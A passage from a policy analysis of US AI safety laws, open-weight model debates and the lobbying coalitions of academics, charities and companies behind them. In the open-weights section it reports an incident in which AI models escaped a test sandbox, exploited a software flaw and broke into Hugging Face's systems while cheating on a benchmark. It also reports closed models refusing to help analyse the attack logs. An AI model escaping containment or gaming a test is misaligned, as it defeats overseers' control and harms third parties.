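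Landay's researchers need to see training data, but Microsoft and BSA, through the copyright alliance, have asked the European Commission to reject itemised lists of copyrighted training material. Scholars and companies agree on "openness" as long as nobody asks the companies to open their data.

### Downloadable, but who can use it?

*When Openness Fails* (2025) distinguishes between what a developer releases, what others can then do with it, and the effects people hope for, such as transparency, and warns that one does not guarantee the next. Anyone may download Kimi K3, for example, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A laboratory would need 14 data-centre chips with 200 gigabytes each just to load the model, and most university groups would have to rent them, perhaps from one of the signatories.

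David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker developed this criticism in *Nature* in 2024. They argued that people wrongly apply ideas about openness from software to AI, and that companies use the word "open" to shape policy in their favour. Even the most open model leaves control with the few firms that own enough computers to train and run large models, so access to a model does not give the public a say in how companies build it.

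Some researchers accept this diagnosis and want public computing facilities, which would give outsiders more power without restricting releases. Others point to evidence of competition. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the balance between open and closed models in one marketplace shifts with their relative price and ability, which suggests that closed developers do face pressure. Smaller models also run on ordinary computers, without a cloud company.

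Lee, Li and Widder (2026) have since examined that last possibility in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, a study of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on personal computers. They classified 7,681 accepted code changes from March 2023 to March 2026. Individuals without company backing made about 65% of the changes in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026. Code for Nvidia's chips received roughly 800 changes, nearly twice as many as code for Apple's. In February 2026 the project's founding team joined Hugging Face, the largest distributor of open models.

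Lee and colleagues conclude that power has moved to chip makers and distributors. Their data support only a weaker claim, because the number of code changes measures work rather than control. Users benefit when Nvidia or Intel pays engineers to improve a free program, and the volunteers' share could have fallen simply because companies did more. Still, the study shows that the firms that support openness in Washington are well placed to profit from it.

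The critique mainly undermines the claim that open weights will by themselves spread power widely. It is not an argument for restricting open models. If a safety law stopped Meta from releasing weights, the largest firms would still own the computers, and outsiders would lose a model they could study.

### What researchers can do with the weights

A user of a closed model sends it text and gets text back. Someone who has the weights can record the model's internal activity at every step, alter part of it and see how the answer changes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some work on interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs) and on alignment (making models behave as intended) needs this access. Researchers with the weights can also test a developer's claims on the same model years later, whereas a company can change or retire a closed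 model in the middle of an experiment.

The most capable open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so American researchers are uneasy about a ban. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

An incident in July 2026 also gave supporters of open models a practical argument. During a test, OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox (a sealed computing environment), exploited an unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so its staff used open models on their own machines. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* cites the case to argue that a closed model's safeguards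 can hinder people responding to an attack. Axios described the break-in as a test of Amodei's argument that open models are hard to control. But OpenAI still held these models, so the incident is better evidence that capable models are hard to contain whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

There is little disagreement about less capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, and Amodei's statement is compatible with that. The dispute is about the few most capable models, which are the ones frontier laws cover.

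### What a developer cannot take back

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often remove these safeguards easily, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Flaws found in open models can also reveal weaknesses in closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that companies currently have little incentive to develop safeguards that would survive modification.

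More testing is justified before an open release because the release can't be reversed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer's tests miss a dangerous ability. If a closed developer notices the misuse after a month and withdraws the model, the expected exposure is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 months. Attackers can use an open model until society has built defences, which might take 24 months, so the expected exposure is 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months, or 24 times as much.

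But if another developer would have published an equally capable open model six months later, the release adds only six months of exposure, or 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 months. That is still six times the figure for the closed model, but a quarter of the figure for an open model with no successor. A six-month gap is realistic, since the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. However, every developer can use the same excuse, and can then cite each release to justify the next.

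The July signatories accepted that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified copies are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argued that defenders need comparable models. This is plausible for software, where a defender can find and repair a flaw with the same tools an attacker uses. Amodei's counterexample was biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years. He said testing should settle these questions, and neither side has yet produced evidence that does.

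### The safety duties, one by one

Suppose a law applies the same duties to two developers with equally capable models, one of which publishes its weights.

| Duty | For the open-weight developer |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety plan | As easy as for a closed developer |
| Report incidents | Possible, but it will hear of fewer |
| Accept audits | As easy |
| Withhold a dangerous model | As easy before release, impossible afterwards |
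| Answer for modified copies | Much harder |
| Keep a shutdown ability | Possible only for copies it runs itself |

An open developer can write a safety plan as easily as a closed one, but an honest plan would be different. A closed developer can count refusals and account monitoring among its protections, while an open developer has to assume that somebody will strip out the refusals, and it will have no accounts to monitor. Its plan to guard the weights against theft matters only until it publishes them.

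A closed developer can find incidents to report by checking its own records for misuse, while an open developer depends on victims, journalists and researchers to tell it. If the reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, the open developer can always meet it, but the state will receive fewer reports. Regulators could make up for this by letting outsiders report incidents directly.

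Publishing a model's weights doesn't make its developer harder to audit. An auditor examines records and interviews staff to find out whether the company followed its own plan. Anyone can examine an open model's behaviour, as open-source developers told the EU in 2023. But the weights don't show whether the company ignored a warning from its own testers, so public scrutiny cannot replace an audit.

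Before release, open and closed developers can both hold a model back, and an open developer can also choose to offer it only as an online service. A rule against releases that create an unreasonable risk will block an open model at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because safeguards do less to reduce its risk. The AI Alliance was therefore right that the original RAISE Act's prohibition would have fallen more heavily on open models. It overstated the effect when it called the clause a de facto ban, since a large open model that posed no unreasonable risk would have passed. After release, an order like the one in the FRONTIER Act could stop the developer from distributing an open model, but not other people from running it.

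The open developers' complaint is strongest on liability for modified copies. A closed developer that lets customers fine-tune its model does so on its own computers, where it can inspect the training data and refuse a customer. An open developer has no contact with the people who modify its model. Under SB 1047 it would have remained responsible for any version that cost less than $10 million to fine-tune, and stripping safeguards costs far less than that. A fairer rule would hold a developer responsible only for what it could have discovered before release, for example by trying to remove the safeguards itself and testing what the model could then do.

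Developers cannot meet the shutdown duty for copies on other people's machines. When the government ordered Anthropic's two models offline, Anthropic could comply because customers had never had the weights. Legislators who debated a "kill switch" for AI in 2026 could require one for training runs and for a company's own services, but users could delete a switch built into published weights. SB 1047's final wording therefore confined the duty to models in the developer's control. Researchers benefit from the difficulty of recalling published weights, because they would not have lost an open model to an order like the one against Anthropic.

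The openness argument is therefore strong against duties that continue after release, but weak against duties that a developer can meet before release or through documentation. SB 53 and New York's amended law mainly impose duties of the second kind. Neither law holds developers responsible for other people's modifications or requires them to shut a model down.

Even the easy duties face the objection that American states can't readily enforce a law against a Chinese laboratory, so users might switch from American open models to Chinese ones that nobody has tested. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. The problem is serious for a rule that forbids releases, because a foreign substitute for the banned model may appear within months, but much smaller for a duty to publish a plan, which leaves the American model on the market.

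### What supports the claims about innovation?

Opponents of safety laws often predict lost jobs and departing companies, but the figures they use rarely measure either. The 400,000 jobs in the Alliance's New York advertisements were an industry's total employment, not an estimate of losses, and CCIA's $600 billion figure was about the federal budget. The Alliance named no company that would leave, and Saxenian expected none to leave California.

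A more careful version of the claim has three steps:

1. Safety duties lead developers to release fewer open models.
2. Firms and researchers then pay more for AI or lose access to it.
3. As a result, they create fewer products, jobs and discoveries.

There is reasonable evidence for the second step. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes a startup, Lindy, that replaced a closed Anthropic model with an open one from the Chinese company DeepSeek to save money, and a founder whose monthly AI bill fell from $800 to nothing. These are anecdotes, but they fit the marketplace data. The third step is plausible for the same reason, though a startup might instead absorb the cost or use an older open model it has already downloaded.

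The first step, the only one that concerns safety law, has the least support. Liability for modified copies could well discourage releases, as even SB 1047's academic supporters expected, but a duty to publish a plan is far less likely to do so. California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue, so even if compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be at most 1% of a covered company's revenue. Most of the July signatories do not train frontier models and would have no such duties.

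The academics in the Open Forum for AI were more cautious than the companies. In their 2025 submission, they listed when "openness regulations" help or hinder innovation as an open research question, and they asked the government to follow the research.

Researchers can now begin to test predictions that regulation would drive AI companies out of California, because SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Seven months later, OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, were preparing to sell shares to the public. That is hard to reconcile with an exodus, but an investment boom could hide smaller losses, and SB 53 is much milder than the bill that prompted the loudest warnings.

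New York's law does not start until January 2027, so economists can compare the two states in 2026, when only California's duties are in force. Suppose AI employment grew by 20% in California and 18% in New York in 2025, then by 15% and 16% in 2026. Growth would have slowed by five points in California and two in New York, and the three-point difference would be a first estimate of the effect of California's law. The estimate would be rough because New York's companies already knew that a law was coming and only a handful of developers in either state are large enough for the main duties to apply.

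## Have academics and companies also helped safety rules to pass?

SB 53 became law with help from professors, charities and one of the companies it regulates. Like the AI Alliance, they were a mixed coalition, so a legislator has the same reasons to ask what each stood to gain and whether the scholars had agreed to what others claimed on their behalf.

### A panel drawn from both sides

The panel that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 drew on both supporters and opponents of the bill. Fei-Fei Li, whose article did much to defeat it, led the panel with Cuéllar and Chayes. Joseph Gonzalez, who had urged the veto, was a senior adviser. The reviewers of the panel's draft included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported the bill, and Ion Stoica, who had signed the letter against it. The panel published its conclusions in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani,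 Singer et al., 2025) on 17 June 2025, after receiving more than 60 comments. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them.

The contributor pages list Li under Stanford alone and Stoica under Berkeley, and do not mention their companies, World Labs and Databricks. A legislator who wanted to take these business interests into account would have had to learn of them elsewhere.

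Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and the panel reported growing evidence since the veto, and even since its own draft of March 2025, that models could help novices build weapons. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Much of this evidence came from the developers' publications, so the scholars on the panel relied on the companies for part of the case for regulating them. The scholars also argued that legislators need not wait for a disaster, because people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode.

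The panel called its approach "trust but verify" and made recommendations on five subjects:

- Transparency. Developers should publish how they acquire data, manage risks, protect model weights and test models before release. In a 2024 index of public disclosure, the major developers scored an average of 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on the effects of their models after release.
- Outside assessment. The panel called it essential, and wanted legal protection for independent researchers, because companies' terms of service often forbid the tests that such researchers need to run.
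- Whistleblowers. Protection might need to cover more than lawbreaking, since a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.
- Incidents. Developers should have to report them and users should be able to. The state should begin with a narrow list of harms and widen it as it learns.
- Thresholds. Training computation works best as a first filter. Generic measures of company size can miss small developers of powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

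The panel also answered the argument that such rules harm innovation. It said that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so publishing it would be little extra burden, and that a fact competitors already know is no longer a trade secret. Developers were disclosing so little, it argued, that a law could make them considerably more open without much loss of secrecy or speed. Some commenters objected to the panel's comparison with tobacco companies, which had hidden their research on smoking, because AI developers publish safety reports voluntarily. The panel replied that it was not claiming AI companies had the same motives.

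### How SB 53 grew and shrank

SB 53 had been a smaller bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Three weeks after the report came out, Senator Wiener announced amendments adding safety plans and incident reports. Encode AI, the youth group that had backed SB 1047, co-sponsored the bill with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. It told the press that the amendments would "codify" the panel's recommendations (Encode AI, 2025).

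A week later, an Assembly committee strengthened the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the 16 July hearing, the committee added yearly outside audits to carry out the panel's advice on independent assessment. The audits would begin only in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that nobody on the committee voted against the bill.

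By 5 September the bill no longer included the audits. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways in which Wiener had narrowed the bill since July "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the main changes with the panel's advice.

| Subject | The panel's advice, June 2025 | The bill in July | The bill as passed in September |
|---|---|---|---|
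| Outside checks | Essential, with legal protection for independent researchers | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Theft of model weights | Start with a narrow list of harms | Reportable within 15 days, even if nobody has come to harm | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Risks from a model's internal use | Oversight is critical | Developers publish their assessments | Developers send the state confidential summaries |
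| Whistleblowers | Consider including contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Developers with the main duties | Avoid generic measures of company size | More than $100 million in yearly revenue | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Maximum fine | Not among its eight principles | $10 million | $1 million |

Removing audits went most clearly against the panel's advice. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that enforcement now relied more on "trust" than on "verify", because the state would usually learn that a company had broken its own safety plan only if an employee came forward. The narrower definition of incidents conflicted less clearly with the panel's advice. A stolen model is dangerous long before anyone dies, but the panel had advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so industry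 lobbyists could cite the panel too.

Neither version of the bill includes legal protection for researchers who test models without a company's permission, a recommendation that would have helped professors directly. The bill did keep CalCompute for university researchers, although the state still had to find the money for it.

It is unclear who asked for each cut. Adam Billen, a supporter of the bill, testified that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to a CalMatters transcript. In September the committee still listed the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet as opposed unless the legislature amended the bill further, though it noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

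The bill's supporters relied on academics' credibility much as its opponents had in 2024. After the legislature passed SB 53, Scott Wiener's office told the press in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that it "enacts recommendations" of some of the world's leading AI experts. Those experts had written that they were not arguing for or against any particular legislation, and the bill no longer contained the audits that legislators had added in their name. This was milder than the AI Alliance's claim to represent unnamed academics in New York, because anyone could compare the California panel's recommendations with the bill.

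### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the weaker text was ready. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it preferred federal law to a patchwork of state rules, but that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree. It also cited the expert panel in support. KQED reported that no other large AI company had yet backed the bill.

Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence SB 53, according to state records that the San Francisco Public Press examined. The sum does not show what the company asked for. It may have argued for the audits and lost, or made their removal a condition of its support.

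Anthropic has to obey the California AI safety law it endorsed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that in December 2025 it became the first major developer to publish a compliance plan. But Anthropic was already publishing reports on its models' risks, so much of the law only made its existing practice compulsory. A rival that published less would have more new work to do.

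### The letters of 2026

On 28 July 2026, four days after the open letter on open-weight models, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

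News reports give different totals because people kept signing:

| Date in 2026 | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 | Stan |
| 29 July | More than 1,200 | Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* |
| Early August | 1,324 | Willison |
| 12 August | 1,376 | Deseret News (2026) |

The copy of the first day's list posted online in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories were therefore anonymous, so legislators could not question them.

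The signatories asked only for the means to slow development later if that became necessary, although an opinion article in Deseret News told readers that they wanted companies to slow down until people could control the models. OpenAI's statement of support, reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, similarly said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The signatories did not endorse a particular bill, and signing did not commit any company to anything.

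Advocacy groups made firmer demands. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to the Senate from 20 organisations and five individuals (ARI, 2026). The signatories wanted binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal law that left states free to go further. They pointed to incidents that summer in which AI systems had escaped human oversight, and wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules".

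The September signatories included safety groups such as Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, and the Institute for Family Studies. No university or AI developer signed. The letter drew its authority from the incidents and the range of its signatories, while the employees' statement relied on inside knowledge. The two groups also disagreed about who should write the rules. The September signatories objected to letting each company write its own safety plan, as SB 53 does.

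### Who endorsed the FRONTIER Act?

The FRONTIER Act would go further than SB 53, as it provides for audits, independent verification and emergency orders. Developers would report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. In an announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, cited that week's news that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment.

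*What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, includes praise for the bill from nine organisations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he also saw flaws. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked it for focusing on a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone. Encode AI said important issues remained.

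Some of the endorsers have a professional interest in the bill. The FRONTIER Act would license competing organisations to verify developers' safety, and Fathom, one of the nine, campaigns for this approach. Another, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on the kind of auditing the bill would require. Both may be right that audits are needed, but a legislator should give less weight to their praise for that part of the bill, as she would to a chip maker's praise for open models. The institute's criticism is more useful to her. It wanted clearer rules for audits and asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

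Other advocates held back their support or gave it late. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the bill better than the June draft but still in need of critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the draft because it would have overridden too many state laws. After the sponsors narrowed that clause, the group called the new version the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI* from Lori Trahan's office.

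### A voluntary alternative

In mid-September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk were all asking for more government oversight, while President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) named six participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

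The accord's advantage is speed. If the companies meet the deadline, they will have auditors about three months after signing, while Illinois's audit requirement does not take effect until 2028 and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. The main objection to such arrangements, made in the September letter, is that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. A company could drop its auditor without breaking the law. The accord may also weaken the case for a statute, since legislators who oppose one can reply that the companies already have auditors.

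### Do the leading companies want rules that hurt their rivals?

Opponents of safety laws argue that leading developers support them because they can afford compliance staff, so the rules protect them from competitors who cannot. Goldman reported in 2024 that critics of SB 1047 expected it to concentrate power in a few rich companies, and that many had been suspicious since Altman asked Congress for regulation in May 2023. Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill would stifle open-source AI and the small businesses that depend on it.

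The charge that safety rules favour large companies could be true. If complying with a law costs every developer $5 million a year, a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 5%. A law without exemptions would therefore favour the larger company.

SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its main duties. Those that have trained a model above the compute threshold must still report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish a short notice with each new model. The notice covers seven items, including the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers bear nearly all of the cost, and the law gives them no advantage over startups.

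However, these exemptions weaken the law. Wiener raised the revenue threshold fivefold between July and September, which answers the criticism that the law protects incumbents. But the panel had warned against generic measures of company size because a developer with $400 million in revenue can train a model as dangerous as Google's, so legislators cannot fully satisfy both Andreessen Horowitz and the panel.

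The companies' conduct, at least until 2026, also fits the charge poorly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI's president helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future, and Meta put $65 million into two super PACs, partly to counter AI legislation it considered burdensome, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The large developers would have had little reason to spend so much fighting such laws if they had expected the laws to entrench them.

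Anthropic could still gain an advantage over other large developers, because it already does much of what SB 53 requires. But a law that costs careless companies more than careful ones is doing what legislators intended. The advantage would be objectionable if the required practices did nothing for safety, or if Anthropic had persuaded legislators to copy its methods when others work as well. The second possibility is less likely because SB 53 lets each developer choose its own methods.

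### Slowing down, and the antitrust suit

A slowdown would more clearly help the leading developers than a disclosure law would. If the best laboratory is six months ahead and every developer pauses for a year, it keeps its lead and goes on selling its best model during the pause. Customers would wait longer for a better one.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued on 18 September 2026. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

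American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would restrict competition, but not competitors who privately agree to hold back their products. The July statement looks protected because it asked for government action, so the subscribers will need evidence of a private agreement. The suit may still make companies more cautious about cooperating on safety. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help.

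In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) wrote that he signed the statement because he agreed with it and that every signatory he knew was sincere. He suspected that critics looked for hidden motives partly because they would find it disturbing if insiders really were this worried. His testimony is good evidence against a plot. But as in Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists, sincere people can support a rule that also enriches their employers, so legislators have to judge the rule itself.

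### A few donors

Critics also say that the safety movement is smaller than it looks, because a few donors pay for much of it. Open Philanthropy's support for the Center for AI Safety was one example in the fight over SB 1047. Goldman reported that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had funded other supporters of the bill. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which signed the September letter.

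Shared funding can make one opinion look like several. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a risk justifies a law, and each warning from an independent group doubles the odds. Five such warnings would raise her estimate to 93%. If all five groups were repeating one donor's view, their warnings should count as one, and her estimate should be 46%.

The donors also had a financial interest. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. A critic can therefore argue that investors in Anthropic funded a campaign for laws that Anthropic could easily comply with.

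The history of the bills counts against that theory, because the advocates wanted stricter rules than Anthropic did in both 2024 and 2025. In the summer of 2024, the Center for AI Safety's affiliate was sponsoring SB 1047 while Anthropic was asking the legislature to weaken it. In July 2025, Encode AI was co-sponsoring a version of SB 53 that included audits, and Anthropic announced its support only after the audits had been removed.

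Shared donors are also unlikely to explain the whole September letter. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen are decades older than the campaign for AI safety, and the Institute for Family Studies is a conservative group with concerns of its own. A legislator could settle the matter by asking each signatory, and each group that opposes safety laws, what share of its budget comes from its two largest donors.

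### What an endorsement is worth when it costs something

The reasoning about industry's warnings also applies to a safety charity's praise. A legislator learns very little from it, because a group founded to win safety laws will endorse nearly any safety bill, well designed or not. She learns more when such a group criticises a safety bill, or when a group that opposed a draft supports the revised version, as Public Knowledge did. Li's panel is informative for a similar reason. Li, its best-known leader, had opposed SB 1047, so the panel was not repeating the arguments of that bill's supporters when it called outside assessment essential.

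A company's endorsement depends on what the company would lose. Suppose the legislator thinks it equally likely that a bill is justified or unjustified. A company that would lose heavily under the bill endorses it with probability 0.30 if it is justified and 0.05 if it is not. Her estimate that the bill is justified then rises to:

(0.50 × 0.30) ÷ (0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 0.15 ÷ 0.175 ≈ 0.86

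A company that would lose nothing, or would gain on its rivals, might endorse with probability 0.90 if the bill is justified and 0.75 if it is not:

(0.50 × 0.90) ÷ (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.75) = 0.45 ÷ 0.825 ≈ 0.55

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is closer to the second case. The largest fine, $1 million per violation, is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company with the main duties, and Anthropic was already doing much of what the law requires. Its support is therefore weak evidence that the risks justify a law, but better evidence that the duties are practicable, because a developer that has to carry them out accepted them. Impracticability was one of the industry's main objections to SB 1047.

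A developer that endorsed the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would take a much larger risk. If a model earned $10 billion a year, a 45-day suspension would cost its developer about $1.2 billion, more than a thousand times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations, none of which was a developer that could receive a suspension order.

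## How much did these coalitions change the rules?

The EU's duties on foundation models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act were weaker than their sponsors wanted, and SB 1047 never became law. Companies or their trade associations lobbied against all four, sometimes alongside academics. They also lobbied Congress to override state AI laws, which it had not done by December 2026.

### Success and influence

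A coalition succeeds if the outcome is close to what it wanted, but it has influence only if the outcome would have been different without it. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) distinguishes the two and measures only success, because a lobbyist may get the desired outcome by luck.

Whether a group succeeded depends on what the final law is compared with. Dür and colleagues measured success as the distance between a group's ideal rule and the outcome if no new law passed, minus the distance between its ideal rule and the final law. For example, if 0 stands for no New York law, 100 for the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it, and 40 for the amended law, the sponsors, whose ideal is 100, score 100 − 60 = 40. A trade group that wanted no law scores 0 − 40 = −40, so the sponsors won on this measure.

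But if Hochul would otherwise have signed the bill unchanged, the starting point is 100 instead of 0, the sponsors score 0 − 60 = −60 and the trade group scores 100 − 40 = 60. The winner depends on what Hochul would have done without the rewrite, which outsiders don't know.

Groups are also more likely to lobby when they expect to succeed, as de Figueiredo and Richter (2013) point out in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*. Suppose governors would veto 80% of one set of 50 bills and 20% of another set of 50, regardless of lobbying. If companies lobby only against the first set, 40 of those bills will be vetoed, compared with 10 of the others, and lobbying will seem to have quadrupled the veto rate even though it had no effect. Lobbying can also look less effective than it is, because companies may fight hardest against the bills most likely to become law.

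Researchers can't see most of what lobbyists tell politicians, and a company may lobby, advertise and donate at the same time. De Figueiredo and Silverman tried to get round these problems by studying the grants that Congress set aside for particular universities from 1997 to 1999. They used overhead rates, the extra money for running costs that universities negotiate with federal agencies, because these changed how much a university lobbied without directly changing what Congress gave it. Lobbying brought a university more money if its local legislator sat on a committee that allocated spending, but had no detectable effect otherwise.

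Nobody can repeat that design with frontier safety laws, because there are only a handful and each developed differently. Evidence on AI has to come from studies of other subjects and from the details of each case.

### When mixed coalitions succeed

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 randomly chosen issues before Congress and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. According to the book's publisher, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, and the system strongly favoured existing policy. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, attribute money's weak effect to the mix of rich and poor groups that usually made up each side. The 98 issues date from around 2000, a decade before super PACs.

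Research on the EU also suggests that a group's lobbying success depends on its coalition. Klüver (2011), in *The contextual nature of lobbying*, used automated text analysis of Commission consultations to study 2,696 interest groups on 56 issues. A group's success varied with the relative size of its coalition and how much attention the issue attracted, but not systematically with the group's own traits. In *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), she concluded that EU institutions trade influence for information, citizen support and economic power, and that influence depends on the coalition's combined supply of these. A coalition of professors, charities and companies can offer all three.

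Dür and colleagues reach a different conclusion about group traits. They interviewed Commission officials about 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010 and recorded 1,043 lobbying positions on 112 disputed issues. Among citizen groups, 65% gained ground and 12% lost it, while among business lobbyists, 39% gained and 44% lost. Most proposals added rules that business opposed, so companies could usually only limit their losses. The study covers only what happened after the Commission made a proposal, so it misses any rule that companies kept off the agenda.

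Early studies found that coalitions brought no benefit or were even linked to less success. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, tested whether having varied members helps, using 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions with more varied interests were significantly more successful on issues that drew many lobbyists, but less successful than uniform ones on issues that drew few. She argues that when many groups are lobbying, politicians worry about adopting a policy without broad support, and coalition partners have more reason to overcome their differences. When few groups are lobbying, working together is still difficult but brings less reward.

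*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) studied jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules proposed by US federal agencies from 2005 to 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but not from bipartisan or business-dominated ones. In contrast to Junk's result, coalitions had more influence when an issue attracted little attention. A likely reason for the difference is that agency officials have to deal with technical comments whether or not the public is watching, whereas politicians worry about voters.

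In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021), Dwidar studied groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. A coalition's variety and financial capacity predicted influence, but joining a coalition did not by itself. Her later research covered 1,700 coalitions for social, racial and economic justice. She wrote in *Power to the Partners*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that the successful ones systematically combined different specialities and had structures that helped members learn and adapt.

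Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) argues that weaker groups look for such partners to make up for a lack of resources. In the years before the 1996 reform of American welfare, for example, advocates for the poor pooled resources with unlike allies. Her evidence is qualitative, so it is better at showing how a coalition worked than how often coalitions win. AI safety charities were in a similar position in 2025, when Anthropic supported SB 53 alongside them.

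None of this research examines academics separately. Dür and colleagues count institutions and professional associations in a category called "other", along with trade unions and public authorities. The studies therefore provide some evidence about mixed coalitions, but little about what academics add to them.

Many groups lobbied on SB 1047, and both sides had mixed coalitions, so variety cannot explain why one side won. On the RAISE Act, the supporters were the more varied group, with unions, parents, startups and scientists. They won in the legislature, where the process was public, but then lost much of the bill in the governor's private negotiations. Even a famous bill can contain clauses that hardly anyone watches, such as the one on whether a developer must report stolen model weights before anyone is hurt.

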